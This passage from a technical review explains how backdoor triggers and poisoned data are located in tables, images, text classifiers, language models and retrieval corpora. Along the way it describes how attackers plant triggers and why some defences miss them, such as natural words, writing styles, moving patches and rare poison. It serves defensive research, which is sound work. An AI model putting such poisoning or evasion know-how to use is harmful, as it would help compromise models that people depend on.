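Here $\eta$ is the share of wrong cells in the table. For each tree $r$, $a_r$ is the chance of its verdict if the cell is wrong, and $b_r$ is the chance of the same verdict if the cell is right.

Suppose 5% of cells are wrong. Tree 1 flags 80% of wrong cells and 1% of right ones, while trees 2 and 3 each flag 30% of wrong cells and 20% of right ones. If only tree 1 flags a cell, the probability $P$ that the cell is wrong is 0.76, so ForestED reports an error, although a majority vote would not. If only trees 2 and 3 flag it, $P$ is 0.02. ForestED estimates these error rates itself. It starts from the average verdict on each cell, uses it to estimate how reliable each tree is, and repeats until the estimates settle. It could still go wrong if most of the trees make the same mistake.

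Wang and colleagues tested ForestED on seven tables. On Hospital, a table with 1,000 rows, its precision was 84% and its recall 69%. Recall was 81% for typos and 84% for rule violations, but 61% for outliers, the kind of error in the 2D-OOB experiment. On a tax table with 200,000 rows, every cell it flagged was an error, but it missed 28% of the errors. Earlier studies used the same tables, so some of them may have been in the training data of GPT-5, the language model ForestED uses.

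*CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) presents a demonstration program that creates realistic errors, such as a number in the wrong unit or a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard, and then tries to find and repair them. For each column, the program trains a model to predict the entry from the rest of the row. It then uses conformal prediction to turn each prediction into a set of acceptable values, which should contain the correct value 99.9% of the time at the paper's setting. If the acceptable incomes for row 3 run from 20,000 to 95,000, the program flags the −1 and replaces it with the model's prediction.

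The program found about 65% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the correct cells. This false alarm rate is higher than the 0.1% expected from the setting, probably because errors elsewhere in a row make the prediction less accurate. In a table of 10,000 cells with 400 errors, these rates would give about 260 true alarms and 65 false ones. With only 50 errors, false alarms would outnumber true ones by about two to one. The program also has an advantage over 2D-OOB, because it trains its models on 80% of the table and adds errors only to the rest.

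These results cannot be set against the AUCs for 2D-OOB, because the tables, errors and measures are all different. But the methods clearly assume different things about what makes a cell suspect. Here is how four errors in the lender's table should appear to each:

| Error | 2D-OOB with the distance term | Table-error detector |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 520,000 instead of 52,000 | Far from the class average | Outside the usual range |
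| Age 23 with 24 years in the job | Noticeable only if predictions get worse | Breaks an obvious rule |
| Branch code 21 instead of 12 | Little effect if the two branches have similar borrowers | Noticeable if another column gives the branch's town |
| Income of 25,000 instead of 52,000, borrower repaid | May lead trees to predict "defaulted" | Noticeable only if other cells predict income well |

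Cell values are most useful for the last error. An income of 25,000 is ordinary, breaks no rule and may fit the rest of the row, but the borrower's repayment is evidence that it is too low. 2D-OOB uses that evidence, which a detector that ignores the label cannot do. However, when the label is false, 2D-OOB also flags correct cells.

How accurately cell values find errors depends on where the errors occur as well as what they look like. Chandler and colleagues distinguish errors that fall completely at random from those that depend on another column or on the value itself. Sun and colleagues tested only the random kind. Suppose instead that branch 30 records every income in thousands, so that 61,000 becomes 61. Trees that use both the branch code and the income can learn the different scale, and their predictions for branch 30 may be as good as for any other branch. The distance term could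 still flag an income of 61, unless so many rows come from branch 30 that such entries are no longer unusual.

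## How accurately do cell values locate a trigger in an image?

The trigger should have the highest cell values in an image, as in row 4 of the lending table, while noisy cells should have low values.

The toy picture shows a handwritten 1 with a bright corner pixel and the false label 7. Suppose that each tree uses a random quarter of the cells, and that trees that use the corner pixel match the label 90% of the time, while trees that don't use it match 10% of the time. The corner pixel then gets a value of 0.90. A stroke cell gets 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30, because a quarter of the trees that use it also use the corner pixel.

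If a dirty scanner had lit the same pixel and the label were still 1, the pixel would have no regular connection with any label. Trees that used it would do no better than other trees, and sometimes worse, so the cell's value would be ordinary or low.

The reversal also requires the trees to have learned the trigger. If there are too few poisoned images for that, the trees that use the corner pixel also predict 1, and every cell gets a value of about 0.10. The model the defender deploys could still have learned the trigger if it learns triggers more easily than a decision tree does.

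### Finding a square in the corner

Sun and colleagues tested 2D-OOB on five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, such as birds and cats, with 1,000 training images for each pair. They stamped a small square in the bottom right corner of 15% of the images in one class and relabelled them as the other class. If the two classes were the same size, 75 images were poisoned in each pair.

They used two kinds of square trigger. The BadNets trigger is a fixed pattern, while the attacker tunes the pixels of a Trojan trigger to excite particular neurons in a network. To check that each attack worked, they trained a decision tree on the poisoned data. Its accuracy on clean images hardly changed, and the trigger worked on more than 75% of held-out images.

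A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. 2D-KNN would have taken too long on all of them, so Sun and colleagues averaged the three colours and then each two-by-two block of pixels, which left 256 grey cells. A cell counted as part of the trigger if the square covered at least one of its four pixels. Each of the 1,000 trees used a quarter of the cells.

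They then ranked the cells within each poisoned image from highest to lowest value. The average AUC was 0.95 for 2D-OOB and 0.83 for 2D-KNN. In the example heat maps, the corner square has the highest values and the animal has low ones, as the toy calculation predicts.

The researchers say about 1% of the cells were poisoned. This must mean 1% of the cells in each poisoned image, or two to four cells. If it meant 1% of the cells in the whole dataset, the trigger would cover about 13% of each poisoned image, and even a perfect ranking would have an AUC of only 0.93.

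With so few trigger cells, the AUC is almost the same as the chance that a random trigger cell outranks a random clean cell in the same image. At an AUC of 0.95, about 12 clean cells outrank the average trigger cell, and at 0.83, about 42 do. A person looking at a heat map could probably still notice the solid block in the corner among a dozen scattered cells, but a program that blanked the four highest-valued cells might miss part of the trigger. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the highest-valued cell belonged to the trigger, which would be more useful for such a program.

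The larger limitation is that the experiment ranked cells only within images already known to be poisoned. It did not test whether 2D-OOB could pick out the 75 poisoned images from the other 925. A cell's rank within its image doesn't show whether the image is poisoned, because every clean image has a highest-valued cell too.

2D-KNN's score may also have little to do with the backdoor. A nearest-neighbour classifier learns nothing from training, and the validation images were presumably clean. A bright square in the corner makes a poisoned image less similar to all the validation images, so it ranks lower among their neighbours and its false label does less harm. This would raise the values of the square's cells even if the attack had failed.

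### Why larger triggers are harder to locate

A trigger that fills more cells is easier for a person to see but can be harder to locate from cell values. As an illustration with invented probabilities, suppose the trigger fills $m$ cells and each tree uses any given cell with probability $q$. A tree predicts the attacker's label with probability 0.9 if it uses at least one trigger cell, and 0.1 if it uses none.

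A trigger cell's expected value is 0.9, since every tree that uses it can recognise the trigger. A tree that uses some other cell misses the whole trigger with probability $(1-q)^m$, so the other cell's expected value is

$$0.9-0.8(1-q)^m$$

The gap between trigger cells and other cells is therefore

$$0.8(1-q)^m$$

As the trigger grows, nearly every tree uses some part of it, and every cell in the image gets a share of the credit.

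The opposite assumption is that a tree needs all $m$ cells to recognise the trigger. A tree that uses one trigger cell has the other $m-1$ with probability $q^{m-1}$, and a tree that uses some other cell has the full set with probability $q^m$. The gap is then

$$0.8\,q^{m-1}(1-q)$$

These are the gaps when each tree uses a quarter of the cells:

| Cells in the trigger | Gap if any one cell is enough | Gap if all are needed |
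|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.05 | almost 0 |
| 20 | 0.003 | almost 0 |

With 1,000 trees, about 92 contribute to each cell's value, so each value has a random error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05. A gap of 0.25 between values would still be detectable, a gap of 0.05 would often be missed, and a gap of 0.003 would be undetectable. Reducing the random error to 0.001 would take about a million trees.

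The calculation fits the experiment reasonably well. The ranking would have been close to random if the trees had needed all four cells of a square to recognise it, so one or two cells were presumably enough.

A defender could change the share of cells that each tree uses, but the two assumptions call for opposite changes. If any cell of a 20-cell trigger is enough, giving each tree 5% of the cells raises the gap from 0.003 to 0.29, although keeping the values stable would take several times as many trees. If a four-cell trigger needs all its cells, the best share is 75%, which raises the gap from 0.009 to 0.08. A defender who hasn't seen the trigger can't know which change to make, so they might have to try several shares.

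The size of the trigger also affects the score of the whole image. Averaged over all the trees, the chance of matching the label is $0.9-0.8(1-q)^m$, the same as for an ordinary cell. This gives an image with a one-cell trigger a score of 0.30, which looks suspect, and an image with a 20-cell trigger a score of 0.90. In ordinary Data-OOB every tree can use every cell, so even a one-cell trigger can give its image a high score. Restricting each tree to a few cells may therefore help to find poisoned images with small triggers. If the trigger is large, both the trigger and the image could go undetected.

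All these gaps are for images with false labels. In a clean-label attack, the label is correct, so the rest of the image also supports it. If trees without the trigger match the label half the time, the gap for a four-cell trigger falls from 0.25 to 0.13. If they match it 90% of the time, there is no gap. But Turner and colleagues got clean-label attacks to work well only by making the images hard to recognise. That would lower the values of the other cells and restore some of the gap. Sun and colleagues tested only false labels.

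### Choosing the size of a cell

Averaging the pixels into larger cells saved time and probably also helped 2D-OOB locate the trigger. A three-by-three-pixel trigger that fits exactly into the corner would touch four grey cells in the reduced image. At full resolution it would fill nine pixels, or 27 separate colour values. If any one of these were enough, the gap would be 0.25 for the grey cells, 0.06 for the pixels and less than 0.001 for the colour values.

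Larger cells, however, dilute the trigger through averaging. The three-pixel square covers one cell completely, two cells by half and the fourth by a quarter. All four count as trigger cells, but the last changes only a quarter as much as the first and may well get an ordinary value. Averaging can also remove a trigger's distinctive pattern or colour. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels becomes plain grey, and a red mark disappears against a grey background of the same average brightness.

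The same trade-off would apply to a photograph 224 pixels wide. Cells 16 pixels wide would form a grid of 196, fewer than Sun and colleagues used. A 20-pixel square in the corner would touch four cells and give a gap of 0.25. A 40-pixel square would touch nine and give a gap of 0.06, and a 60-pixel square would touch 16 and give a gap of 0.008. A defender could repeat the calculation with several cell sizes and look for a patch that stands out at one of them.

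### Triggers that spread out or move

Some triggers cover the whole image. An attacker can blend in a faint pattern, apply a colour filter or warp the image slightly. All the cells are then trigger cells, so there are no clean cells to rank them against.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, study what a trained network actually uses in such an image. They look for the smallest mask $M$ that leaves the network's output $f$ nearly unchanged:

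$$\min_M\ \|f(x)-f(x_M)\|_1+\alpha\|M\|_1+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(M)$$

$$x_M=x\odot M+\delta\odot(1-M)$$

The mask gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1. Pixels with mask values near 1 stay as they are, and a random colour $\delta$ replaces those with values near 0. The first term penalises any change in the output, the second keeps the mask small, and the third, total variation, keeps it smooth. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms. The method explains the network's output on one image, not what that image contributed to training, so it is not data valuation.

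In tests on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, the masks revealed the trigger for three attacks that used small patches or scattered pixels. The other eight attacks used triggers that covered the whole image, but their masks were also faint and sparse, and mostly away from the main object. Huang and colleagues then kept only the masked part of each trigger in the training images, which was about 40% of the picture for these eight attacks. The original triggers still worked about as often at test time, so a network can evidently learn a spread-out trigger from part of it.

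Redundancy affects these masks differently from cell values. A mask has to keep only enough of the trigger to preserve the output, so it can leave out extra trigger cells and show only a fragment. An area covering 40% of a picture is also not a precise location. Huang and colleagues report an average score of 96%, where chance is 50%, but this measures how well mask size separates poisoned images from clean ones, not how well the mask matches the trigger.

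Cell values computed with trees could miss a small trigger that moves between images. Suppose an attacker stamps a four-cell square at a random position in each of 75 poisoned images. The 75 squares cover 300 cells, spread over 256 positions, so any one position contains part of the trigger in only about one image. A tree treats each position as a separate column and has almost no chance of learning the pattern. A convolutional network could still learn it, because it looks for the same local patterns everywhere in an image. The cell values would then look harmless even though the deployed network had a backdoor.

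*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports tests on models that take both images and text, with 10% of the training data poisoned by a black square in the centre of the image, the same square at random positions, or a checkerboard patch. Recall was high for all three, but it measures how many of the poisoned examples were found, not whether the patches were located within them.

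Other defences treat compact and spread-out triggers separately. *GARD* (2026), a defence for models that link images with text, applies one disturbance to the whole image and another to a single square. It adjusts the pixels in the square to change the model's internal representation of the image as much as possible:

$$p^\star=\arg\max_p\Big[1-\mathrm{sim}\big(\bar f(x\text{ with patch }p),\ \bar f(x)\big)\Big]$$

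Here $\bar f$ is the representation and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity. The square can reveal that a model is unusually sensitive to local changes, but it may not resemble the attacker's trigger or show where the trigger was. According to Abbasi and colleagues, defences that look for patches suit compact triggers that the attacker reuses across images, and researchers are moving away from methods based only on position.

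### Ordinary features with high values

A cell can have a high value even if no attacker has altered the image. In a model that separates aeroplanes from cars, cells showing sky may predict "aeroplane" well. But sky usually fills many cells, so most trees use some of it and no single cell stands out much. A small copyright mark that appeared only on aeroplane pictures from one agency would be more misleading. It could produce the same bright spot on the heat map as a trigger, especially in pictures where the aeroplane is hard to recognise.

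Huang and colleagues found a similar overlap in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For a gender classifier, they selected the 0.5% of photographs with the smallest masks. People with blond hair or heavy make-up were heavily over-represented among them. The network used these features as shortcuts, although nobody had planted them as triggers.

A defender can paste a suspicious patch onto other images and see whether the prediction changes. This shows whether the patch controls the model, but the tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues pasted onto ImageNet pictures would also pass the test. To show that someone planted the patch, the defender needs other evidence, such as where the images came from.

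### Neural networks and full-size photographs

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well 2D-OOB or 2D-Shapley locates triggers in full-resolution photographs, or a test of either method using neural networks trained on images. Sun and colleagues leave neural networks for complex images to future work. Switching to them would not be simple, because the defender would have to train hundreds of networks. A standard convolutional network also expects a complete grid of pixels, so leaving out random cells would bring back the problem of holes.

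The closest test is by Bacha and George, who map the influence of single pixels in a training image on one chosen output. They added a red square to the corner of training pictures of sheep, then fine-tuned a network on correctly labelled photographs of sheep and cows, each 224 pixels wide. The network came to rely on the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. For one such mistake, a standard explanation of the test image highlighted the sheep, because that image had no square. The map of the most influential training image highlighted the square.

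They also ran a larger version of the experiment on CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs, ships and cars. They added a coloured patch to some of the training pictures of dogs, varying the share from 0% to 100% over 17 levels, and then added the patch to test pictures of ships. As the share of patched dogs rose, the network misclassified more of the patched ships, and more of the highlighted training pixels fell inside the patch. This setup closely resembles a clean-label attack that adds a trigger without making the images harder to recognise.

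The results are promising, but the tests were small. At each level, Bacha and George used five test images and the ten most harmful training images for each. They report no AUC for finding the patch. Instead, they measured the share of the top 10% of pixels that lay inside it, so a patch covering less than 10% of the image could never score 100%. The method also needs a bad output to start from, while 2D-OOB does not.

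A separate experiment gives better evidence that the highlighted pixels matter. Bacha and George kept the top 20% of pixels in a training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the chosen test image fell by 0.08 on average, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% instead. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically clear at 70%.

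The precision a defender needs in locating a trigger depends on the repair. Abbasi and colleagues describe Februus, a defence that removes the suspected region from an incoming image and fills in the gap before the network classifies it. If the removed region is too small, enough of the trigger may remain to activate the backdoor.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, backdoored 36 networks and tried to locate the triggers in ImageNet photographs with seven standard explanation methods, which highlight the parts of an input that matter to its prediction. They scored each method by drawing a box around the highlighted area and dividing its overlap with the true trigger by the total area the two covered. For example, a 20-by-20-pixel box placed five pixels to one side of a trigger of the same size would score 300/500 = 0.60. Six of the seven methods failed to highlight the whole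 trigger.

For VGG-16, one of the networks, the scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.66 with a 20-pixel square in the corner and from 0.22 to 0.54 with a 60-pixel square. The researchers then replaced the pixels inside each box with those of the original photograph. Depending on the method, this restored the correct prediction for 63% to 98% of images with the small square, but only 24% to 64% of images with the large one. Parts of a large trigger outside the box could presumably still activate the backdoor. The decline with larger squares was less consistent when the squares were in random positions.

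These figures may partly reflect the design of the test. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that the test does not guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change in prediction. If the network also used other parts of the photograph, an explanation that correctly highlighted them would score lower.

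## Can a trigger be located in text?

Sun and colleagues suggest using words as cells, but they tested 2D-OOB only on tables and images. Text is easier in one respect, because removing a word from a sentence leaves no gap to fill. But words have no fixed columns, so a trigger word that appears at a different place in each review is as hard for trees to learn as a square that moves around an image.

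A defender could instead give each word in the vocabulary its own column, with a 1 if the review contains it and a 0 if not. If the trigger were the word "cf", every poisoned review would have a 1 in the same column, and 2D-OOB could run as it does on a table. But this discards word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" become the same row. Leaving out cells also changes what the others mean, since "good" means something different without "not".

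Not every trigger is a word. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists rare words such as "cf" and "bb", but also whole prompts, the current year and future events. *Lethe* (2025) adds topics, sentence structures and writing styles. A search for a single trigger word has no correct answer if the trigger is a style such as biblical prose.

"Locating the trigger" can also mean three different things:

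- finding the words that drive one prediction;
- finding the words in the training data that taught the model the behaviour;
- finding strings that activate the backdoor in the trained model.

A string that activates a backdoor may never have appeared in the training data. In the text attack that Goldblum and colleagues describe, the trigger determines the prediction even though none of the poisoned sentences contains its words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also made backdoored models give harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

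### SCOUT: averaging over the training set

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, look for words that push many training examples towards the same class. Suppose the lender also trains a classifier on loan officers' notes, and an attacker has added "cf" to some notes about defaulters and relabelled them "repaid". SCOUT has five steps:

1. Drop examples from the larger classes until all classes are the same size, and train a small temporary model, called the probe, on what remains.
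2. Take each training example with the target label, here "repaid". Delete one word at a time and record how far the probe's score for "repaid" falls.
3. Average these falls for each word, over all the target-class examples that contain it.
4. Mark the words whose average is above a chosen percentile.
5. Delete every target-class example that contains a marked word, discard the probe, and train the final model on the rest.

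In symbols, the effect of word $w$ in example $x$ and its average effect are

$$S(w,x)=f_c(x)-f_c(x\setminus w),\qquad \bar S(w)=\frac{1}{|T_w|}\sum_{x\in T_w}S(w,x)$$

Here $f_c$ is the probe's score for the target class $c$, $x\setminus w$ is the example without the word, and $T_w$ is the set of target-class examples that contain it. With invented numbers:

| Word | Fall in the score, in three notes | Average |
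|---|---|---|
| cf | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4 | 6.1 |
| reliable | 2.0, 0.3, 1.0 | 1.1 |
| income | 0.4, −0.6, 0.2 | 0.0 |

Each fall shows what drives the probe's prediction, not what a probe trained without the word would have learned. The average fall over the training set is a reasonable stand-in for the latter, provided the probe has learned the backdoor.

Afane and colleagues also define a confidence interval for each average, but SCOUT chooses words only by percentile, so it marks words even in a clean dataset. With a cutoff at the 99th percentile, it would mark 100 of 10,000 different words. The defender also has to know the target class or repeat the search for each class.

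The SCOUT paper tests its defence on four existing attacks and three new ones, whose trigger words fit the surrounding text. ViralApp makes a classifier label social media addicts as healthy when they mention an invented app. Fever pushes diagnoses towards hypertension, and Referral makes a medical chatbot recommend a particular provider. The attacks poisoned between 5% and 10% of the data. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the models and datasets in the paper's results. ONION is an older defence that removes words that make a sentence less fluent.

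| Attack | Trigger | No defence | ONION | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Rare words such as "cf" | 97% | 15% | 12% |
| AddSent | "I watch this 3D movie" | 97% | 22% | 12% |
| SynBkd | A sentence structure | 77% | 52% | 33% |
| StyleBkd | Biblical style | 97% | 58% | 49% |
| ViralApp | "TikTalk", the invented app | 98% | 71% | 33% |
| Fever | "fever" | 86% | 64% | 28% |
| Referral | Words about eyesight | 76% | 62% | 30% |

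SCOUT is only slightly better than ONION against rare-word triggers. Its advantage is much larger when the trigger is a natural word, because a word like "fever" does not make a medical note less fluent. These attacks still worked against SCOUT about three times in ten, and the biblical-style attack worked about half the time.

The result for the trigger "I watch this 3D movie" is better than one might expect, because SCOUT deletes only one word at a time. If any four of the five words were enough to activate the backdoor, each word would appear to have no effect. The models presumably learned to rely on one or two of the words.

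A natural trigger is harder to find when it is also common in clean examples of the target class. Suppose a word is the trigger in 50 poisoned notes, where its average fall is 6, and also appears in 450 clean "repaid" notes, where its average fall is zero. Its overall average is then 0.6, below that of "reliable" in the table. The trigger in the Fever attack is probably easier to find, since few clean descriptions of hypertension mention a fever.

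Clean accuracy never fell by more than 2.3 percentage points in the classification tests. For one model under the Fever attack, it rose from 78.8% to 93.9%, which is hard to explain by the removal of some training examples and may be a misprint. SCOUT increased training time by 19% to 32%.

None of these figures is a detection rate. Afane and colleagues do not report how often the marked words included the real trigger, or what share of the deleted examples was poisoned. A fall in attack success is good evidence that SCOUT removed poison, but only indirect evidence that it found the trigger.

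### Attention and gradients

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, start from a different position. Their defender has downloaded a model that someone else trained, and wants to check each input as it arrives. Their method, X-GRAAD, takes two measurements for each word. One is the attention the word receives, meaning how heavily the network draws on it when it builds its representations of all the words in the input. The other is the size of the gradient, which shows how much a small change in the word's embedding would alter the score of the predicted class. The suspicion score of word $k$ is

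$$s_k=(a_k-\bar a)\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g}$$

where $a_k$ is the attention, $g_k$ is the size of the gradient, and the bars are averages over the input. Suppose one word in a four-word input receives 2.2 units of attention and the others receive 0.6 each, so the average is 1. If the gradients are 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their average is 2, and the first word scores $1.2\times 3=3.6$. The other three have negative scores, because they receive less attention than average.

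X-GRAAD gives the whole input the score of its most suspicious word. If this score exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in that word, so that the trigger no longer matches, and runs the model again. The threshold for most models is the 95th percentile of scores on clean text, so the method should alter about 5% of clean inputs. For ALBERT, a compact model whose scores are less spread out, Das and colleagues had to use the 65th percentile, which means altering about 35% of clean inputs.

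The main tests used rare-word triggers. On BERT, a widely used text model, all three attacks had a success rate of 0.0% on all three datasets, but on DeBERTa they still succeeded between 2% and 49% of the time. In one test on ALBERT, the attack succeeded 20% of the time and clean accuracy was only 81.5%, about ten points lower than with the other defences.

X-GRAAD also worked against a clean-label attack that used "cf" as its trigger and poisoned 20% of the data. It cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.2% and raised accuracy on triggered reviews from 48% to 91%.

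Three further tests used short phrases as triggers. They were all run on BERT and film reviews:

| Trigger | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the silver quill" | 100% | 1.2% | 91.8% | 90.9% |
| "a crimson echo" | 100% | 5.8% | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| "james bond" | 83% | 2.2% | 92.4% | 91.4% |

In the examples Das and colleagues show, the model relied mainly on one word of each phrase, such as "crimson" or "bond". This explains why a method that looks for the single most suspicious word could stop an attack triggered by a phrase. It also means the method may reveal only part of the trigger. The phrases are grammatical but unusual in film reviews, so the tests provide little evidence about trigger words like "fever" and none about writing styles used as triggers.

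Das and colleagues show where the highest scores fall in several sentences, including one with "tq" as the trigger, but they don't report how often these scores locate the trigger overall. A defender who has the training data could score it the same way after training, although they did not test this.

### Token scores in RepT

RepT, which traces a bad response to whole training examples, can also score the tokens within them. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. Li and colleagues use the same kind of gradient as for whole examples, but take it at each token rather than only at the first word of the response. They scale each gradient to length 1, and score token $j$ of a training example by

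$$I_j=\Big(\sum_i \hat g_i^{\,\text{query}}\Big)\cdot \hat g_j^{\,\text{train}}$$

Each training token's score is a sum over the tokens of the bad response, and it is high if the training token's gradient points in a similar direction to theirs. The calculation needs only one backward pass per example, so it adds little computation once the suspicious examples are known.

The closest evidence on which words taught a model a behaviour is a single case from Li and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples, 100 of which contained factual errors, such as giving the chemical symbol for silver as Na instead of Ag. When a model answered that element 47 (silver) was Na, the token scores highlighted "Na" in the training responses about Roman coins and precious metals. The scores picked out the right word, but a simple search for "Na" would also have found it.

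The RepT paper suggests that the method could also find a subtle trigger phrase. But as described, RepT scores only the gradients at the response's tokens and ignores those at the prompt's. In the paper's own backdoor experiment, the trigger was the token "TY" at the start of the prompt. RepT could show which words of a poisoned response taught the bad behaviour, but it would have to include the prompt's gradients to locate "TY".

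### Scoring prompts and retrieved documents

Two methods from 2026 locate words more reliably, but neither examines training data.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, study models that start with a completely blanked-out answer and fill in many words at once. Such a model can also estimate what belongs in any gap in the prompt. Their defence, UNMASK, uses this ability to separate triggers from words that matter for ordinary reasons. The suspicion score of token $i$ is

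$$\phi_i=\text{influence}_i\times\frac{m_i}{m_i+c_i}$$

UNMASK measures a token's influence by blanking it out and calculating how much the predicted answer changes at the five positions that change most. The fraction measures how poorly the token fits its surroundings, where $c_i$ is the probability the model gives the token when the rest of the prompt is visible, and $m_i$ is the probability when the whole prompt is blank.

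Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and also contains the trigger "widdershins". These numbers are invented:

| Token | Influence | $m$ | $c$ | Fraction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| widdershins | 3.0 | 0.00002 | 0.000002 | 0.91 | 2.73 |

"France" has more influence on the answer, but the rest of the prompt makes it a likely word. Both parts of the score are necessary. Detection was no better than chance in one test with influence alone, and UNMASK missed about a third of the triggered prompts in another with the fraction alone.

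Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK detected an average of 99.3% of triggered prompts while flagging 5% of clean ones. The best older method detected 54.8%. The highest-scoring token was the trigger in 94% to 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the model and attack. This measures location directly, which the SCOUT and X-GRAAD results do not. Wang and colleagues then used the triggers they found to retrain the models on 512 clean prompts, which reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%.

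Most of the triggers were single rare words, such as "flummoxed" and "lollygagged", or the computer command "sudo". UNMASK also detected every triggered prompt in tests with the ordinary words "please", "given" and "function", again with 5% false alarms. However, the attacker put these words in front of the prompt, where they may not have fitted the sentence. In 16 tests with triggers of several tokens, a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random clean one at least 95% of the time. A topic used as a trigger would probably be much harder to find, because the words of a text about one topic predict each other well.

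*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which deals with poison that never enters the training data. Many systems answer a question by retrieving documents and passing them to a language model. An attacker can plant documents that all support the same false answer, without changing the model.

TRACE measures how strongly each token $x_i$ in a retrieved document affects the probability of a fixed phrase $y$, "Yes, the answer is:":

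$$\text{influence}(x_i)=\big\|\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x)\big\|_2$$

TRACE keeps the five most influential tokens in each document, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. Phrases that recur in several documents become candidates. It then repeats the calculation with each candidate in place of the fixed phrase, and raises an alarm if influential tokens again recur across documents.

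With balanced settings and three models, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If attackers targeted one question in a hundred, only about 6% of alarms would be genuine. With more sensitive settings, TRACE usually detected over 90% of attacks. The words it picked out then matched the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on two datasets and at least 70% on a third.

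TRACE finds the planted answer rather than a trigger. It can also mistake agreement among clean documents for an attack. Its false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 sets of clean documents that Chen and colleagues assembled, each with at least three documents supporting the correct answer. Khaddaj and colleagues describe much the same problem in training data, where a strong natural feature can look just like a planted one.

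### Recovering a trigger from the model alone

Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, searches for strings that activate a backdoor, and it needs no training data or suspicious input to do so. According to The Hacker News, it relies on three signs of tampering. A backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned examples and can reproduce them. When the trigger is present, the model's attention concentrates on it in isolation, and its output becomes much less random. Partial or approximate versions of the trigger can also activate the backdoor.

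The scanner first extracts memorised text from the model, then picks out short strings that might be triggers. It scores each string for signs of a backdoor and returns a ranked list. It needs no further training and no guess about what the attacker wanted. However, the defender must have the model's files, so a customer cannot scan a closed model. The Hacker News reports that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output.

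*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises Microsoft's evaluation of the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. According to the same paper, the method is mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore text that almost matches the trigger.

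A working trigger is enough to show that a model has a backdoor, but it is less useful for cleaning the training data. If the scanner returns an approximate version of the original trigger, searching the data for that exact string may find nothing, and the defender would have to look for similar strings too.

One experiment suggests that drawing out memorised text may not work when the trigger is a topic combined with a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, as a test of the scanner's starting assumption rather than the whole scanner. Only one text related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it lacks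 the obsessive tone. An investigator who noticed it would have a clue to the topic but no string to search for.

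## When do these defences fail?

In most of the experiments above, researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of the data. An attacker who plants material in a large public dataset may control a far smaller share, and even a good detector then produces mostly false alarms.

### Rare poison

At fixed error rates, a detector's precision falls as poisoned examples become rarer. Suppose a detector finds 95% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On a dataset like the one in Sun and colleagues' trigger experiment, which had about 75 poisoned images among 1,000, it would flag about 71 poisoned images and nine clean ones, a precision of 89%. If 250 documents were poisoned in an illustrative corpus of 100 million, it would flag about 238 poisoned documents and a million clean ones. Its precision would be 0.02%, and an inspector would have to read about 4,200 flagged documents for each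 poisoned one found.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned, and the detector has recall $r$ and false alarm rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

To reach 50% precision on the large corpus, the detector could wrongly flag only about 2.4 clean documents per million. The lowest false alarm rate in the CIFAR-10 comparison above was 0.01%, or 100 per million, which is about 40 times too high.

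The rarity of poison matters less to a defender who deletes every flagged document without reading it. This would remove 1% of the corpus and leave about 12 poisoned documents, perhaps too few to install a backdoor. But the detector would have to keep its 95% recall when poison is this rare. An attacker could also plant 5,000 documents, so that about 250 remain after filtering.

### The 250-document study

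The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text. They also varied the amount of text and ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

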